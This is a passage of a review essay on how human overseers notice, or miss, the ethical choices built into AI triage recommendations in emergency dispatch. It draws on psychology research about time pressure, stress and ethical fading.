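# Human oversight of AI recommendations in high-stakes emergency decisions

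## What the overseer of an emergency recommendation has to notice

In human oversight of AI recommendations, an AI system proposes an action or a priority, and a person, the overseer, has the authority to accept, change or reject it before it takes effect. In an emergency, the overseer may be a dispatcher, a triage nurse, a doctor or the commander at a disaster site, and may have only seconds or minutes to decide.

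Since December 2023, Seattle's fire department has used AI prompts that suggest transferring a 911 caller to a nurse line instead of sending an ambulance, as Beekman (2026) reported in *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls*. In a hypothetical call, a man says he has felt dizzy and sick since the morning, and the prompt appears while the dispatcher is still asking questions. The dispatcher is free to ignore it. If the call is transferred, the nurse can give the man advice, direct him to a clinic or order an ambulance after all.

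The decision is partly a medical judgment about how likely this man is to be seriously ill, but it also determines who waits and how many real emergencies the service will miss to keep ambulances free for other people. The same is true of all triage, the sorting of patients or callers by urgency or expected benefit to decide whom to serve first.

A dispatcher may never notice that the prompt contains an ethical choice. Another may notice, think it over and decide badly. A third may judge well but have no ambulance to send, or work under a protocol that forbids sending one. The call log could look the same in all three cases, though the remedies would differ. A warning on the screen might help the dispatcher who has not noticed the choice, but it would do nothing for the one with no ambulance.

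Emergencies add pressures that could interfere at any of these points. Time pressure means having less time than the decision would normally take, because of a set limit or because delay does harm. Acute stress is a short, intense physical and mental response to a demand that may exceed a person's resources. Moral urgency is the sense of a duty to act at once because delay will harm someone. These pressures often occur together, but experienced people can stay calm under time pressure and novices can panic without it.

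### From the call to the log

In a typical design, the software first takes in data from the call. In Seattle, a prompt can depend on the caller's words, pace and tone, according to the fire chief's account in Beekman, *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage*. A model turns the data into a score, which engineers read as the probability of serious illness. The model is trained on old calls, each labeled with its outcome. The service sets a threshold, and a call that scores below it triggers the prompt. The display presents the prompt in a form a busy person can take in at a glance, perhaps a short message with no number. Then the dispatcher decides. Later a supervisor may review the call, and the findings may lead the service to adjust the model, the threshold or the dispatcher's training.

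The developers of a triage model make a value judgement before any dispatcher uses it, when they decide what counts as "seriously ill". It could mean that the patient died within a day, that a hospital admitted him, or that the paramedics thought the trip worthwhile. A model trained to predict only deaths may well give a low score to a woman lying in great pain on her kitchen floor with a broken hip. Later, if the service doesn't follow up with diverted callers, its reviews will catch needless ambulances but miss callers who needed one and didn't get it. This is because crews report when they find nothing wrong, but a diverted caller who gets worse at home goes unrecorded unless somebody checks.

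Bellenguez, Brauner and Tsoukiàs (2024), in *From decision aiding to the massive use of algorithms*, distinguish the analysts who design an algorithm from the decision-makers who use it. They argue that the analysts' choice of objectives and performance measures shapes the advice even when nobody states those choices. In their running example, a trader who plans a delivery route by hand tries to keep it short but cannot search every possibility, so some slack remains and the driver can adapt the day a little. Optimisation software removes that slack. The objective left out the driver's rest, though nobody had decided it was worth nothing. The same could happen in ambulance dispatch. Dispatchers who apply a loose rule by hand have room to make an exception for the occasional caller who worries them for no reason they could write down. A service that tunes its software to find every divertible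 call leaves less room for those exceptions.

Bellenguez and colleagues also describe a gap in responsibility. Analysts can write only general rules, and only in advance. Decision-makers tell them at the outset what they want, but cannot pass on everything they know from experience about the exceptions. Each side can assume the other is handling a problem when neither is. The argument is conceptual, with an illustration, and does not establish how often this happens. The gap makes the dispatcher especially important, because only the dispatcher has both the caller on the line and the power to stop the recommendation.

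A lack of ethical attention is different from two familiar failures, automation bias and overreliance. Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice instead of looking for evidence oneself. Overreliance means following a recommendation when it is wrong. A dispatcher can avoid both and still miss the ethical issue by checking the man's symptoms carefully but never asking who bears the risk if he goes to the nurse line.

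### What a threshold decides

In the threshold the trade-off takes a numerical form, and the arithmetic is short enough to do in full. Let *p* be the probability that a caller is seriously ill, *C* the cost of a needless ambulance and *H* the harm of a missed emergency, with *C* and *H* in the same units. If the service sends an ambulance, it loses *C* whenever the caller turns out not to be seriously ill, so the expected loss is (1 − *p*)*C*. If it diverts the caller, it loses *H* whenever the caller is seriously ill, and the expected loss is *pH*. Sending is the better choice when

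(1 − *p*)*C* < *pH*, which rearranges to *p* > *C*/(*C* + *H*).

The threshold depends only on the ratio of *H* to *C*. If the service regards a missed emergency as 99 times as bad as a needless ambulance, the threshold is 1/(1 + 99), or 1%; if 19 times as bad, it is 1/(1 + 19), or 5%.

Suppose that 1,000 callers have scores between 1% and 5%, with an average risk of 3%. They all get an ambulance if the threshold is 1%, and all go to the nurse line if it is 5%. Raising the threshold from 1% to 5% therefore diverts about 30 seriously ill people and avoids about 970 needless ambulances. Whether that is better overall depends on how much worse it is to divert a seriously ill caller than to send a needless ambulance. If it is 99 times worse, diverting these callers does 30 × 99 = 2,970 units of harm, against 970 for sending ambulances to them all. If it is 19 times worse, diverting them does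 570 units of harm, against the same 970. The two options are equally harmful at a ratio of a little over 32 to 1.

The callers and the model's accuracy are the same in both cases. The cases differ only in how bad someone thinks it is to miss an emergency. A manager who raises the threshold from 1% to 5% because the ambulance budget is tight has adopted the 19-to-1 ratio, even if nobody thought about it. The ratio can always be worked out from the threshold. A threshold of 2% implies a ratio of 49 to 1, and a threshold of 10% implies 9 to 1.

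The formula leaves a good deal out. Nurses will catch some of the emergencies that come through, and if they catch half of them in time to prevent any harm, the effective *H* halves and a threshold of 1% should rise to about 2%. The cost *C* also varies. On a quiet morning a needless ambulance uses fuel and an hour of a crew's time, but when every other vehicle is out, the next caller may die because of it. A service with a fixed threshold counts those the same. The formula also leaves out who is harmed. Thirty missed emergencies weigh the same whether they fall evenly across a city or mostly on people who struggle to describe their symptoms in English, though many people would think the second pattern worse.

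The dispatcher sees only a message such as "consider nurse line". To notice the ethical choice, the dispatcher would have to realise that the message means the patient's risk is below 5%, not that the patient is well, and that the 5% threshold reflects a judgement about how many missed emergencies are acceptable.

### One ventilator, two patients

A ranking can hide even more. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a hospital has one free ventilator and two patients who need it. The ventilator would raise patient A's probability of survival by 0.6, and A would live 10 more years after surviving. It would raise patient B's probability of survival by 0.4, and B would live 50 more years.

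A doctor who wants to save as many lives as possible gives the ventilator to A, because A is more likely to survive (0.6 against 0.4). A doctor who wants to save as many years of life as possible gives it to B, because the expected gain is 0.4 × 50 = 20 years for B and 0.6 × 10 = 6 years for A. A lottery gives both patients an equal chance, but on average it saves fewer lives than choosing A (0.5 against 0.6) and fewer life-years than choosing B (13 against 20). Its defenders can accept these losses if they think neither patient has the stronger claim.

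The doctors here could agree on every medical fact and still disagree about who should get the ventilator. Authorities have to settle that question when they adopt crisis standards of care, the rules set in advance for rationing treatment when demand exceeds supply. The people who specify ranking software have to settle it too. Even "best chance of survival" requires a decision about what to compare. If a ventilator would raise A's chance of survival from 0.3 to 0.9 and B's from 0.55 to 0.95, A would benefit more and is in greater danger without it, but B would be more likely to survive with it.

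The screen may show only that patient B ranks first and patient A second. A doctor reading it cannot tell whether the ranking is based on life-years, the chance of survival with treatment or a random draw, and could easily take it for a clinical finding. If the doctor then checked the ranking against the oxygen readings and scans, they would find no mistake.

### Four components of moral action

James Rest, an American psychologist of moral development, divided moral behaviour into four components. Awareness, which he called moral sensitivity, means recognising that a decision affects others' interests or rights in a way that calls for ethical judgement. Judgement is working out which action is right. Motivation is putting that action ahead of other aims, such as clearing the queue or staying out of trouble with a supervisor. Action, which Rest called moral character, is the persistence and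 skill to carry the choice through.

For the dispatcher speaking to the dizzy man, awareness would mean realising that diverting him puts him at risk so that others need not wait. Judgement would mean deciding that this risk is too great, for example because of his age and because he is alone. Motivation would mean still wanting to act on that judgement while knowing that colleagues follow nearly every prompt, and action would mean getting an ambulance to him.

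The components have a logical order, but people do not always follow it. *Taking the First Step Toward a Moral Action* (Jordan, 2007), a review of attempts to measure the awareness component, quotes a later statement by Rest and colleagues that the components have no set sequence in time and feed back into one another. A dispatcher might start sending an ambulance, feel uneasy about the prompt and only afterwards see why. A person can also be strong in one component and weak in another. In a study of dental students that Jordan describes, scores for awareness and moral judgement were correlated among first-year students (0.51) but not reliably among more senior ones (0.24). Judgement accounts for only about 10–15% of the variation in moral behaviour. Reasoning well about a case in an ethics class therefore does not show that someone would notice it at work or act on it.

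Inability to act is easy to mistake for indifference. *Ethical Challenges and Considerations in Dysphagia Management*, a review of research on therapists who treat swallowing disorders, found much about recognising ethical problems and reasoning through them, but much less about motivation and action. It connects this gap with medical hierarchies and with pressures such as lack of time and fear of litigation. The gap is in the research literature, so it may partly reflect what researchers chose to study. Still, more training in recognising problems would not help a therapist who already sees the problem but cannot get the senior doctor to change the plan.

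Being able to notice a moral issue is also different from actually noticing it. *Chinese insurance agents in "bad barrels"*, a study of ethics in insurance sales, follows the business-ethics researcher Reynolds in separating moral awareness, the determination that a situation has moral content, from ethical sensitivity, the ability to make that determination. Other writers use the two terms interchangeably, but the distinction matters in emergencies. An experienced dispatcher may see the issue at once in a training room but miss it on the fortieth call of a night shift, despite still having the ability to recognize it. If hurry or stress causes such lapses, a test of ability under calm conditions will not reveal them.

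### How to tell whether anyone noticed

An emergency service can easily count how often its dispatchers reject a recommendation, but this override rate does not show how vigilant they are. A dispatcher who overrides 10 of 100 prompts may have considered who would bear the risk each time and agreed with the other 90, or may have accepted 90 without thinking and rejected 10 because those callers were shouting. If the recommendations are good, even a fully aware dispatcher might override none.

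The overseer's choice is also poor evidence of what they noticed. Bebeau (2008), in *Promoting Ethical Development and Professionalism*, points out that people can conform to a profession's norms without consciously deciding to follow them. A dispatcher who sends the ambulance out of habit, for example, has done the right thing without noticing anything. Likewise, people who see a lapse call the professional unethical, though the cause could lie in any of Rest's components.

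To measure awareness directly, researchers usually present a case, in writing or on video, and record which issues people raise. The results depend heavily on what people are told beforehand. In one study that Jordan reviews, medical students received a case and were told to list all the ethical issues in it. In another, 111 television viewers watched a news story about a hit-and-run accident and were then interviewed, supposedly about their opinions of TV news. On average, these viewers mentioned 3.6 of the 11 ethical issues that the researchers had in mind, and 1.7 of the 6 groups of people with a stake in them. According to Jordan, people who are told to look for ethical issues no longer have to take the first step, which is realising that the situation is a moral one. It is uncertain whether the overseer of a recommendation will take that step, because dispatch software does not flag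 ethical issues.

A study from disaster robotics shows how a prompted test can overstate people's ability to notice problems. In *Exploring the ethical sensitivity of Ph.D. students in robotics*, Battistuzzi, Grassi and Sgorbissa (2024) had 21 doctoral students read an interactive story about a drone expert at an earthquake site. The story began by explaining what an ethical issue is, and at four points students had to state whether they saw one. Because the plot branched, not every student read every case. Twenty of 21 students saw an issue when a funder pushed for the use of unfinished drones in real rescues, 9 of 13 when the expert admitted having little experience landing the drones on water, 2 of 5 when the team had forgotten its spare generators, and 19 of 21 when filming might capture casualties.

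That last figure is less impressive than it looks, because ten of the 19 students repeated a point the text had already made, that the team must protect civilians' privacy. The water-landing case is more informative about oversight. Of the four students who saw no ethical problem there, two explained why, and both said roughly that the incident commander would know the risks and could decide. They treated having a human decide as enough to settle the ethical question. If designers of decision support think the same way, the overseer will be reviewing choices whose problems everyone else expected the overseer to catch. A sample of 21 students from one Italian university cannot show how common this attitude is.

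Jordan found that coders usually agreed on how to score answers to these instruments, but the scores often failed to correlate with things they ought to predict. Professional or ethics education was associated with higher awareness in some studies but not in others, and in a marketing study, people with formal ethics education scored lower. Results were most consistent for features of the situation, with greater potential harm raising awareness. Emergencies involve a great deal of potential harm, so they could sharpen people's attention to it rather than make them morally blind. None of the instruments Jordan reviewed dealt with emergency dispatch or triage, and a later one, presented in *Moral sensitivity in business* (Schmocker, Tanner and colleagues, 2021), is again for business.

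Dispatchers may not be able to explain their thinking accurately after a call. Rest, Narvaez and colleagues (2000) argue in *A Neo-Kohlbergian Approach to Morality Research* that people can report the products of their thinking but not the mental operations behind them, and that an explanation given afterwards may be a reconstruction. So a dispatcher who learns that the man died might sincerely remember having had doubts. People also often understand more than they can put into words, so an interviewer who credits only articulate answers will underrate them.

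In a fairer test, researchers would interrupt a simulated call when the recommendation appears and ask the overseer what matters in the decision, before anyone has mentioned ethics. They would also need to include some cases with no ethical issue, to catch people who say "ethics" every time. Jordan describes a similar study of 103 auditors, who each read one case with a severe ethical problem, one with a mild problem and one with none. However, the auditors handled one case at a time and had no queue waiting.

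### Urgency and complexity together

Tina Comes, who studies decision-making in disasters, argues that crises pose a special problem for AI support because they combine urgency with complexity. People normally take longer over decisions with wider consequences, and a city may spend years planning a district. Decisions in a crisis have consequences just as wide but must be made quickly, without waiting for better information, and an exceptional number fall due in the first phase. A checklist can handle urgent but simple decisions, and there is time to consult on complex ones that are not urgent, but responders after an earthquake often face decisions that are both urgent and complex.

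According to Comes, the result is cognitive and moral overload. People focus on local, operational choices with immediate effects and discount important cues, especially about long-term consequences and how their choices distribute benefits and burdens. A threshold or ranking hides much the same considerations. The overseer would then pay least attention to distribution when the recommendation doesn't show it.

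Comes also doubts that the usual advice on designing AI for human control applies in emergencies. One standard principle is that actions should be incremental and reversible, but in a crisis many are neither. Most automation researchers assume one operator with one machine, whereas in a disaster officials, volunteers and residents all make decisions at once and their roles keep shifting. No one has turned the principles that guide relief work, such as humanity and solidarity, into a form that software can apply, so a recommendation may rest on a quite different aim. Comes wants people to settle in advance which principles should prevail and which may give way, and proposes using decision theory, which has methods for finding out what trade-offs people accept.

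This paper is a research agenda that draws on earlier studies of crises. It contains no experiment with responders using AI, and it leaves open how much of what responders overlook is explained by overload rather than a lack of information. It applies most clearly to disasters. A single emergency call is urgent, but the rest of the city is working normally, and the dispatcher has a protocol for most calls. Comes also acknowledges that automated models can offer people an escape from cognitive and moral overload. That relief can also weaken oversight, because someone who accepts a recommendation to avoid a hard choice has little reason to look for the choice it contains.

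## How hurry, stress and moral urgency affect the noticing of ethical issues

Comes's warning about moral overload needs evidence from people who faced an ethical issue and had a reason to miss it. Psychologists have collected some, mostly from people deciding without AI. Few of the participants worked in emergency services, and most experiments recorded what people chose rather than what they noticed. A well-known exception is an experiment conducted in an alley in Princeton in December 1970.

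### Hurry in a Princeton alley

In *From Jerusalem to Jericho*, Darley and Batson (1973) told students at Princeton Theological Seminary that they were taking part in a study of seminarians' careers. Each student read a short passage and prepared a three-to-five-minute talk about it. Some read the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which two religious officials walk past a man robbers have left half dead, and an outsider stops to help him. The rest read about jobs for seminary graduates. An assistant then sent each student to the building next door to record the talk. He told some that they were late and should hurry, some to go straight over, and some that they had a few minutes to spare.

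The route led past a man slumped in a doorway with his head down and his eyes closed, who coughed twice and groaned. He was working for the experimenters, who wanted it to be unclear whether he needed help or was drunk or dangerous. He scored each student's response without knowing how much of a hurry the student was in. Students scored 0 if they failed to notice that he might need help, 1 if they noticed but didn't offer any, and 2 to 5 if they helped, which ranged from telling somebody about him to refusing to leave his side.

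Of the students with time to spare, 63% offered some kind of help, compared with 45% of the middle group and 10% of those who thought they were late. The subject of the talk made no statistically significant difference (53% of those with the parable helped, against 29% of the others), although with only 40 students in the analysis, a real effect could easily have gone undetected. Several students on their way to speak about the Good Samaritan stepped over the man. The type of religious commitment students reported in an earlier questionnaire did not predict whether they helped.

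These percentages combine the 0s and 1s, so they do not show whether the hurried students missed the man's need or noticed it and walked on. The published averages partly answer this. They imply that the most hurried group had ten members, who scored 7 points in total. One of the ten helped and so scored at least 2, which leaves at most 5 points for the other nine. Each of those nine scored 0 or 1, so at least four scored 0, meaning they did not notice the man's need. The helper scored at most 5, so at least two of the others scored 1, meaning they noticed his need but did not help.

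The same arithmetic suggests that hurry also reduced helping among students who had noticed the man's need. Between three and six of the ten hurried students saw that he might need help, and only one of them gave any. Five of the eight unhurried students helped, so even if all eight noticed, more than half of those who noticed acted. It is less clear whether hurry reduced noticing itself. At least four of the ten hurried students missed the man's need, but up to three of the eight unhurried students may have missed it too. The groups are too small for any of these comparisons to be strong evidence.

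In doubtful cases, the experimenters used a questionnaire to separate students who hadn't noticed that the man might need help from those who had noticed but didn't offer any. It asked when they had last seen someone who seemed to need help, and a student who was ashamed of walking past might have left the man out. In the interview that followed, almost all the hurried students mentioned him as someone who, on reflection, might have needed help. Darley and Batson concluded that many had not realized this while they were near him. Some of these students said they never saw the scene as calling for an ethical decision. Others seemed agitated when they arrived, and the researchers thought they had decided not to stop. They were already late for someone who was counting on them, and helping the man would have meant letting that person down. The researchers wrote that "conflict, rather than callousness,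 can explain their failure to stop."

This second explanation matters for emergency work, where people usually hurry for someone else's sake. It also means that the experiment cannot separate the effects of time pressure from those of the obligation that caused it, and a student running late for a film might have behaved differently.

### Stress at work and in the ambulance

Stress could interfere with ethical decisions in at least two ways. Selart and Johansen (2011), in *Ethical Decision Making in Organizations*, draw on older research in which people under stress noticed fewer cues and focused on those relevant to their task. Moral issues are often peripheral to the task, so they would be among the first things people miss. Stress might instead weaken self-control, so that people notice the issue but are less willing to make an effort for others. The researchers point out that a reminder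 would be of much use only in the first case.

Two separate surveys of project leaders at a Swedish engineering company tested whether stress was linked to recognizing unethical behavior and to engaging in it. Both surveys asked about stressful situations at work, such as taking the blame for other people's mistakes. In the survey on recognition, 38 leaders rated how justifiable their behavior was in 11 hypothetical cases where they had done something unethical, such as skipping parts of a quality check to deliver a project on time. In the survey on action, 39 other leaders said whether they would do such things.

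Leaders who reported more stress were only slightly more inclined to call the acts justifiable, and the correlation (0.14) was not significant. The correlation between stress and willingness to act unethically was higher (0.33) but also not significant. Selart and Johansen concluded that stress has little influence on whether people recognize an ethical issue and more on what they do. Two surveys of fewer than 40 people are weak evidence for this, since a gap of this size between two such correlations could easily arise by chance. Overload, the kind of stress closest to time pressure, had no significant link with either outcome.

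The measure of recognition is also doubtful, because a leader might see that skipping a safety check is a moral matter and still call it justifiable. The researchers themselves note that a dilemma is far easier to spot in a written case than at work, where people have to look for the relevant facts while handling other tasks. The surveys also covered chronic office stress, which may have little in common with the acute stress of a bad emergency call.

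In *The Impact of Stress on Paramedic Performance During Simulated Critical Events*, LeBlanc, Regehr and colleagues (2012) studied acute stress by putting 22 advanced care paramedics through a low-stress and a high-stress simulated case. Anxiety and cortisol, a stress hormone, rose more in the high-stress case. The paramedics' scores on a checklist of specific actions did not differ significantly between the two cases, but their overall performance was rated lower in the high-stress one. In their written reports after the high-stress case, they included more information that had not been part of the scenario, though they left out no more than they had after the low-stress case.

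The paramedics may still have been able to carry out the steps they had rehearsed but managed the case as a whole less well. If so, a service that audited only the steps would miss this decline. The evidence is modest, because a sample of 22 might be too small to reveal a real drop in checklist scores. The pattern in the reports also doesn't fit well with the idea that stress narrows what people take in, since that should have led to more omissions. The invented details are a reason to be wary of what stressed people later say they noticed.

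LeBlanc and colleagues measured clinical performance, so their results bear only indirectly on ethics. Experiments on moral behaviour under acute stress have had mixed results. Forbes, Aydogan and colleagues (2024), in *Acute stress reduces effortful prosocial behaviour*, found that stressed people put less effort into helping others. Speer, Martinovici and colleagues (2023), in *The acute effects of stress on dishonesty are moderated by individual differences*, gave people a task on which they could cheat, apparently without being checked. Stress made the relatively dishonest participants cheat more and the relatively honest ones cheat less. If the same held for emergency staff, an average across a control room could show no effect of stress even if some dispatchers became less honest and others more honest.

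### What moral dilemmas leave out

Many more experiments have used sacrificial dilemmas, in which the only way to save several people is to harm one. In the footbridge case, a runaway trolley will kill five workmen unless someone pushes a large stranger off a bridge into its path. The psychologist Joshua Greene proposed that people have a quick emotional reaction against doing such harm, and that slower reasoning can override it in favour of saving more lives. If so, people in a hurry should be less willing to sacrifice one person to save several.

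Tinghög, Andersson and colleagues (2016), in *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making*, tested whether time pressure changes moral decisions in 1,102 people in Sweden, Austria and the United States. Half had at most 35 seconds to answer each of four dilemmas, and the others had to wait at least 35 seconds. The hurried group approved of sacrificing one person to save others in 48.6% of cases and the delayed group in 45.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. The effect varied by dilemma. Hurried people were more willing to push a stranger off a bridge (25% against 15%), the opposite of what Greene's theory predicts, but somewhat less willing to throw a dying man out of an overloaded lifeboat. In a separate task with a seven-second limit, time pressure had no significant effect on whether people gave money to charity.

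The 35-second limit may not have felt like much of a hurry. The researchers used a jellybean puzzle to check that time pressure made people more intuitive, and hurried people chose the tempting wrong answer more often (34% against 18%). But the puzzle had a seven-second limit, so this result does not show that the 35-second limit had the same effect on the dilemmas.

Results from the wider literature are similar. *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction* (Rehren, 2024) combined 68 studies with 14,003 participants. Researchers limited people's time, gave them a second mental task, tired or stressed them, or prompted them to think more or less carefully. The pooled effect was tiny, 0.06 standard deviations in the direction Greene predicted, and not statistically significant. Small studies that contradicted the theory also seemed to be missing from the published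 record, and one standard correction for this changed the estimate to −0.02.

Some experiments on acute stress did find an effect. *Anticipatory Stress Increases Deontological Inclinations* describes two that used the Trier Social Stress Test, in which participants have to speak and do mental arithmetic in front of an unresponsive panel. In both, stressed participants were less willing than others to do harm for a greater good, at least in some kinds of dilemma, and in one they were also more sensitive to moral rules. Both experiments were small, and Rehren's analysis includes them. For chronic stress, Zou, Wu and Liu (2025), in *No Detectable Effects of Chronic Stress on Moral Decision-Making Are Found*, reanalysed an earlier positive result and ran a replication, and found no effect either time. Even if the acute effect is real, it does not look like moral blindness, because people who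 hold more firmly to a rule against harming others have noticed that someone may be harmed.

None of these results, positive or null, can settle whether pressure stops people from noticing. Suppose a share *n* of people notice that someone needs help, a share *c* of those who notice choose to help, and nobody helps without noticing. The share who help is then *n* × *c*. If *n* is 0.9 and *c* is 0.7, 63% help. If hurry halves either number, 31.5% help, and an observer who counts only the helpers cannot tell which number changed. In a written dilemma, *n* is about 1 because participants read who will die and then judge whether it is morally right to act, so time pressure can change the result only through *c*. Rehren's finding suggests that time pressure changes *c* very little on average in sacrificial dilemmas, but it does not test whether time pressure changes *n*.

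The difference may help explain why a recent experiment on helping had the opposite result to the Princeton one. In *The influence of self-relevance under time pressure on moral decision-making*, Zhang and Huang (2026) gave 150 people recruited at a Chinese university 30 short scenarios. In each, the participant was busy with an important task while someone else was in danger, and had to choose between helping and carrying on. Participants chose to help in 34% of cases with no time limit, 62% with three seconds to choose, and 69% with 1.9 seconds.

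In the Princeton study, seminarians in a hurry helped less. But they had to work out for themselves that a man in a doorway might be ill, whereas Zhang and Huang's participants read that someone was in danger and had unlimited time to read it. Both results make sense if hurry mainly interferes with working out what is happening. The results may also differ for other reasons. For example, Zhang and Huang's participants only had to press a key that stood for helping, while the seminarians were keeping a real person waiting.

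### Which people urgency makes visible

Moral urgency might be expected to help people notice ethical issues. In the best-known theory on this point, the management scholar Thomas Jones argued in 1991 that people are more likely to recognise an issue as moral, reason about it carefully and act on it when its moral intensity is greater. He named six components: how great the consequences are, how likely they are, how soon they will come, how close the decision-maker feels to those affected, how concentrated the effects are on a few people, and how widely society agrees that the act is right or wrong.

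Jones called the third component temporal immediacy, meaning how soon the harm would occur. Time pressure is how little time the decision-maker has, and either can occur without the other. A ward manager with ten minutes to finish a rota is under time pressure, even if the resulting shortage of nurses won't occur until next month. A family deciding whether to withdraw life support faces an immediate death but may have no deadline. The two coincide in many emergency calls, so their effects would be hard to separate in a study of real calls.

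According to Selart and Johansen, later studies support the main elements of Jones's model. Jordan's finding that greater potential harm raises awareness of ethical issues also fits the model. On this view, a dispatcher would be more alert to ethical issues in a frightening call than in a routine one.

Jones's theory can also support a less comforting prediction, that urgency could fix a dispatcher's attention on one person and lead the dispatcher to overlook everyone else the decision affects. For example, a caller may be struggling to breathe when only one ambulance is free. The danger to the caller is immediate and falls on one person. Sending the ambulance puts others at risk, but they are strangers who have not called yet. Any one of them will probably be fine, and nobody knows who will not be. Their combined risk may be greater than the caller's, but on Jones's account it has less moral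 intensity because it is remote, uncertain and spread across many people.

These two predictions could both be true, although they sound opposed. A dispatcher might feel strongly that the call is a moral matter while thinking about fewer people. This dispatcher would score as fully aware on a questionnaire whose only question was whether the call raised an ethical issue.

The evidence on narrowing is indirect. In a second experiment, Zhang and Huang named a friend, an acquaintance or a stranger in the same scenarios. Closeness affected participants' choices far more than the time limit did. Without a limit, they chose to help friends in 91% of cases and strangers in 19%, compared with 98% and 35% under the tightest limit. Time pressure therefore did not concentrate help on friends. The gap shrank from 72 percentage points to 64, though perhaps only because help for friends had almost no room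 to rise. Each scenario also had just one person in danger, so the experiment could not test whether participants forgot about others.

The Princeton results complicate the idea of the visible victim. The man in the doorway was the nearest person and plainly in view, yet the hurried students mostly kept their commitment to someone in another building whom they could not see. They seem to have attended to the person their task was about. In an emergency control room, that person is usually the caller, so both ideas predict that dispatchers will attend to the caller. The predictions differ if managers define the task differently. Dispatchers who have heard all week that their job is to keep ambulances free might overlook the caller.

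Researchers could test whether urgency narrows attention by giving participants one ambulance and a queue of patients, varying how desperately one caller pleads, and asking participants to list everyone their decision affects. If urgency does narrow attention, the lists should get shorter as the pleading gets more desperate. If participants' instructions matter more, the lists should change when the experimenter changes the stated goal.

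### Ethical fading and ethical blindness

In 2004 the psychologists Ann Tenbrunsel and David Messick coined the term "ethical fading" for a process in which people stop noticing the ethical side of a decision. They can then follow self-interest or their organisation's demands without discomfort and still think of themselves as ethical.

*Ethical Fading as Systemic Vulnerability* (Codreanu, 2026) distinguishes ethical fading from two ideas that writers often confuse with it. In moral disengagement, a concept from the psychologist Albert Bandura, a person sees the moral problem and then explains it away, for instance by giving the harm a bland name or holding a superior responsible. Normalisation of deviance happens to organisations over years. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described it in a study of NASA in the years leading up to the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Engineers had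 found erosion in the seals of the booster rockets, and each safe flight made the damage seem more acceptable, until the engineers no longer classed it as a departure from the standard.

Ethical fading, moral disengagement and a shift in what staff count as failure could all occur in a dispatch centre. A dispatcher who thinks of diverting a caller purely as a way to manage vehicles shows ethical fading. One who thinks "this could go wrong for him, but the protocol is not my decision" has noticed the issue and disengaged from it, so only the first dispatcher needs help with noticing. If the first few diverted callers who got worse at home caused no trouble for the service, staff might gradually stop regarding such cases as failures.

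Guido Palazzo, Franciska Krings and Ulrich Hoffrage describe a related state, which they call ethical blindness, a temporary inability to see the ethical dimension of a decision. People in this state would see that dimension in other circumstances and may later be shocked by their decision. The researchers argue that everyone has to frame a decision in some way, and that a person who constantly uses the same frame, under pressure from the situation and the organisation, may become unable to switch to another. This explanation seems to fit emergency work better than one that relies on self-interest, because a dispatcher or triage nurse rarely gains anything from giving a patient lower priority.

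There is much less evidence for these mechanisms than their popularity might suggest. Palazzo and his colleagues offer a theoretical model. Codreanu reviews 42 sources and proposes a way to diagnose moral erosion in organisations, but adds no new data and says the framework still needs testing. Codreanu's article is also unclear about how fast fading happens, since it first describes fading as gradual erosion and later classes it as something that occurs within a single decision. A short pause might interrupt fading that happens within one call, but would come too late if fading builds up over months of shifts.

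The hurried seminarians are probably the closest thing to a direct observation of the temporary lapse that Palazzo and his colleagues describe. Some of them failed to see a man's need as they passed him, but almost all could see it in an unhurried interview soon afterwards. However, the interviewer asked about the man if the student had not mentioned him, and it is easier to recognise a need once somebody has drawn attention to it.

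### When time pressure helps

Some people decide well in a hurry. Selart and Johansen cite the psychologist Gary Klein's work on experts, including research in which chess masters kept up their standard of play under extreme time pressure. The usual explanation is pattern recognition. An experienced fire commander sees that a fire resembles earlier ones and knows from them what to do, without comparing options, so there is little deliberation for a deadline to cut short. Selart has since argued that chief surgeons, pilots and fire officers more or less have to develop a tolerance for stress if they are to function ethically.

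It is uncertain how far skill at quick recognition extends to ethical issues. Dispatchers can become quick at recognising a stroke because crews tell them when they were right. If nobody tells them what happened to the callers they diverted, they cannot learn which diversions should have worried them. A dispatcher with twenty years of experience could then be very good at the medical part of the job but hardly better than a beginner at noticing who bears the risk.

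Time pressure can also help people who are stuck. Fradera (2015), in *How time pressure improves decision making in emergencies*, describes a study by Alison, Power and colleagues of a two-day exercise about an aeroplane crash over a city. Nearly 200 professionals from 14 agencies, including the police, health and transport services, worked in separate rooms with the information their own agency would have had. The researchers followed six critical issues. When an issue needed more than two agencies, people were more likely to act successfully if they felt short of time. Otherwise, they kept collecting information within their own agency and did not coordinate with the others.

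The hurried teams were the ones that looked beyond their own room, which seems to count against the view that pressure always narrows attention. However, this evidence comes from only six issues in one exercise, and the issues differed in more than their deadlines. The outcome measured was also successful action, so the exercise does not show whether anyone noticed more or fewer ethical questions.

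The researchers explain the delays as decision inertia. When every option is bad, people expect to regret whatever they choose, so they put off choosing. In *Virtue, Choice, and Storytelling*, May, Palace and colleagues (2025) distinguish this from neglect because someone experiencing inertia knows that action is necessary but is held back by an inner conflict. In their own experiment, 119 people worked through an immersive simulation of a high-stakes incident. Grim stories that spelled out the consequences reduced inertia. Participants who relied more on intuition and feeling tended to hesitate more. This seems to conflict with the claim that intuition is what gets experts through a crisis, though these participants may have had no relevant expertise.

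Inertia therefore occurs after a person has noticed the ethical problem. A commander who cannot decide which of two flooded districts to evacuate first has usually seen the problem already, and a deadline may help them choose. A deadline could be harmful, however, if the commander has not yet realised that there is a second district.

The crash exercise also included an issue with no clear deadline, the handover from the emergency services to the local authority. Fradera reports that the agencies still communicated effectively about it, with less discussion within each agency and more between them. The strategy group had named the handover as an overall goal, and teams began planning for it during the first response.

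## How time pressure and high stakes change reliance on AI advice

A deadline may push a commander who is hesitating between two flooded districts to choose one. If an AI system has already ranked the districts, the quickest way to choose is to accept its ranking. Psychologists have run many experiments on whether people accept more wrong advice when they are in a hurry, mostly with volunteers doing simulated screening, matching or diagnosis. The results are mixed, partly because the experimenters measured different things.

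### How a time limit could raise overreliance

The most obvious reason time pressure could increase reliance on AI advice is that people look at less of the other evidence. A dispatcher who has time for three questions instead of ten may not learn that a dizzy man fell last week, so the AI's prompt has more influence on the decision.

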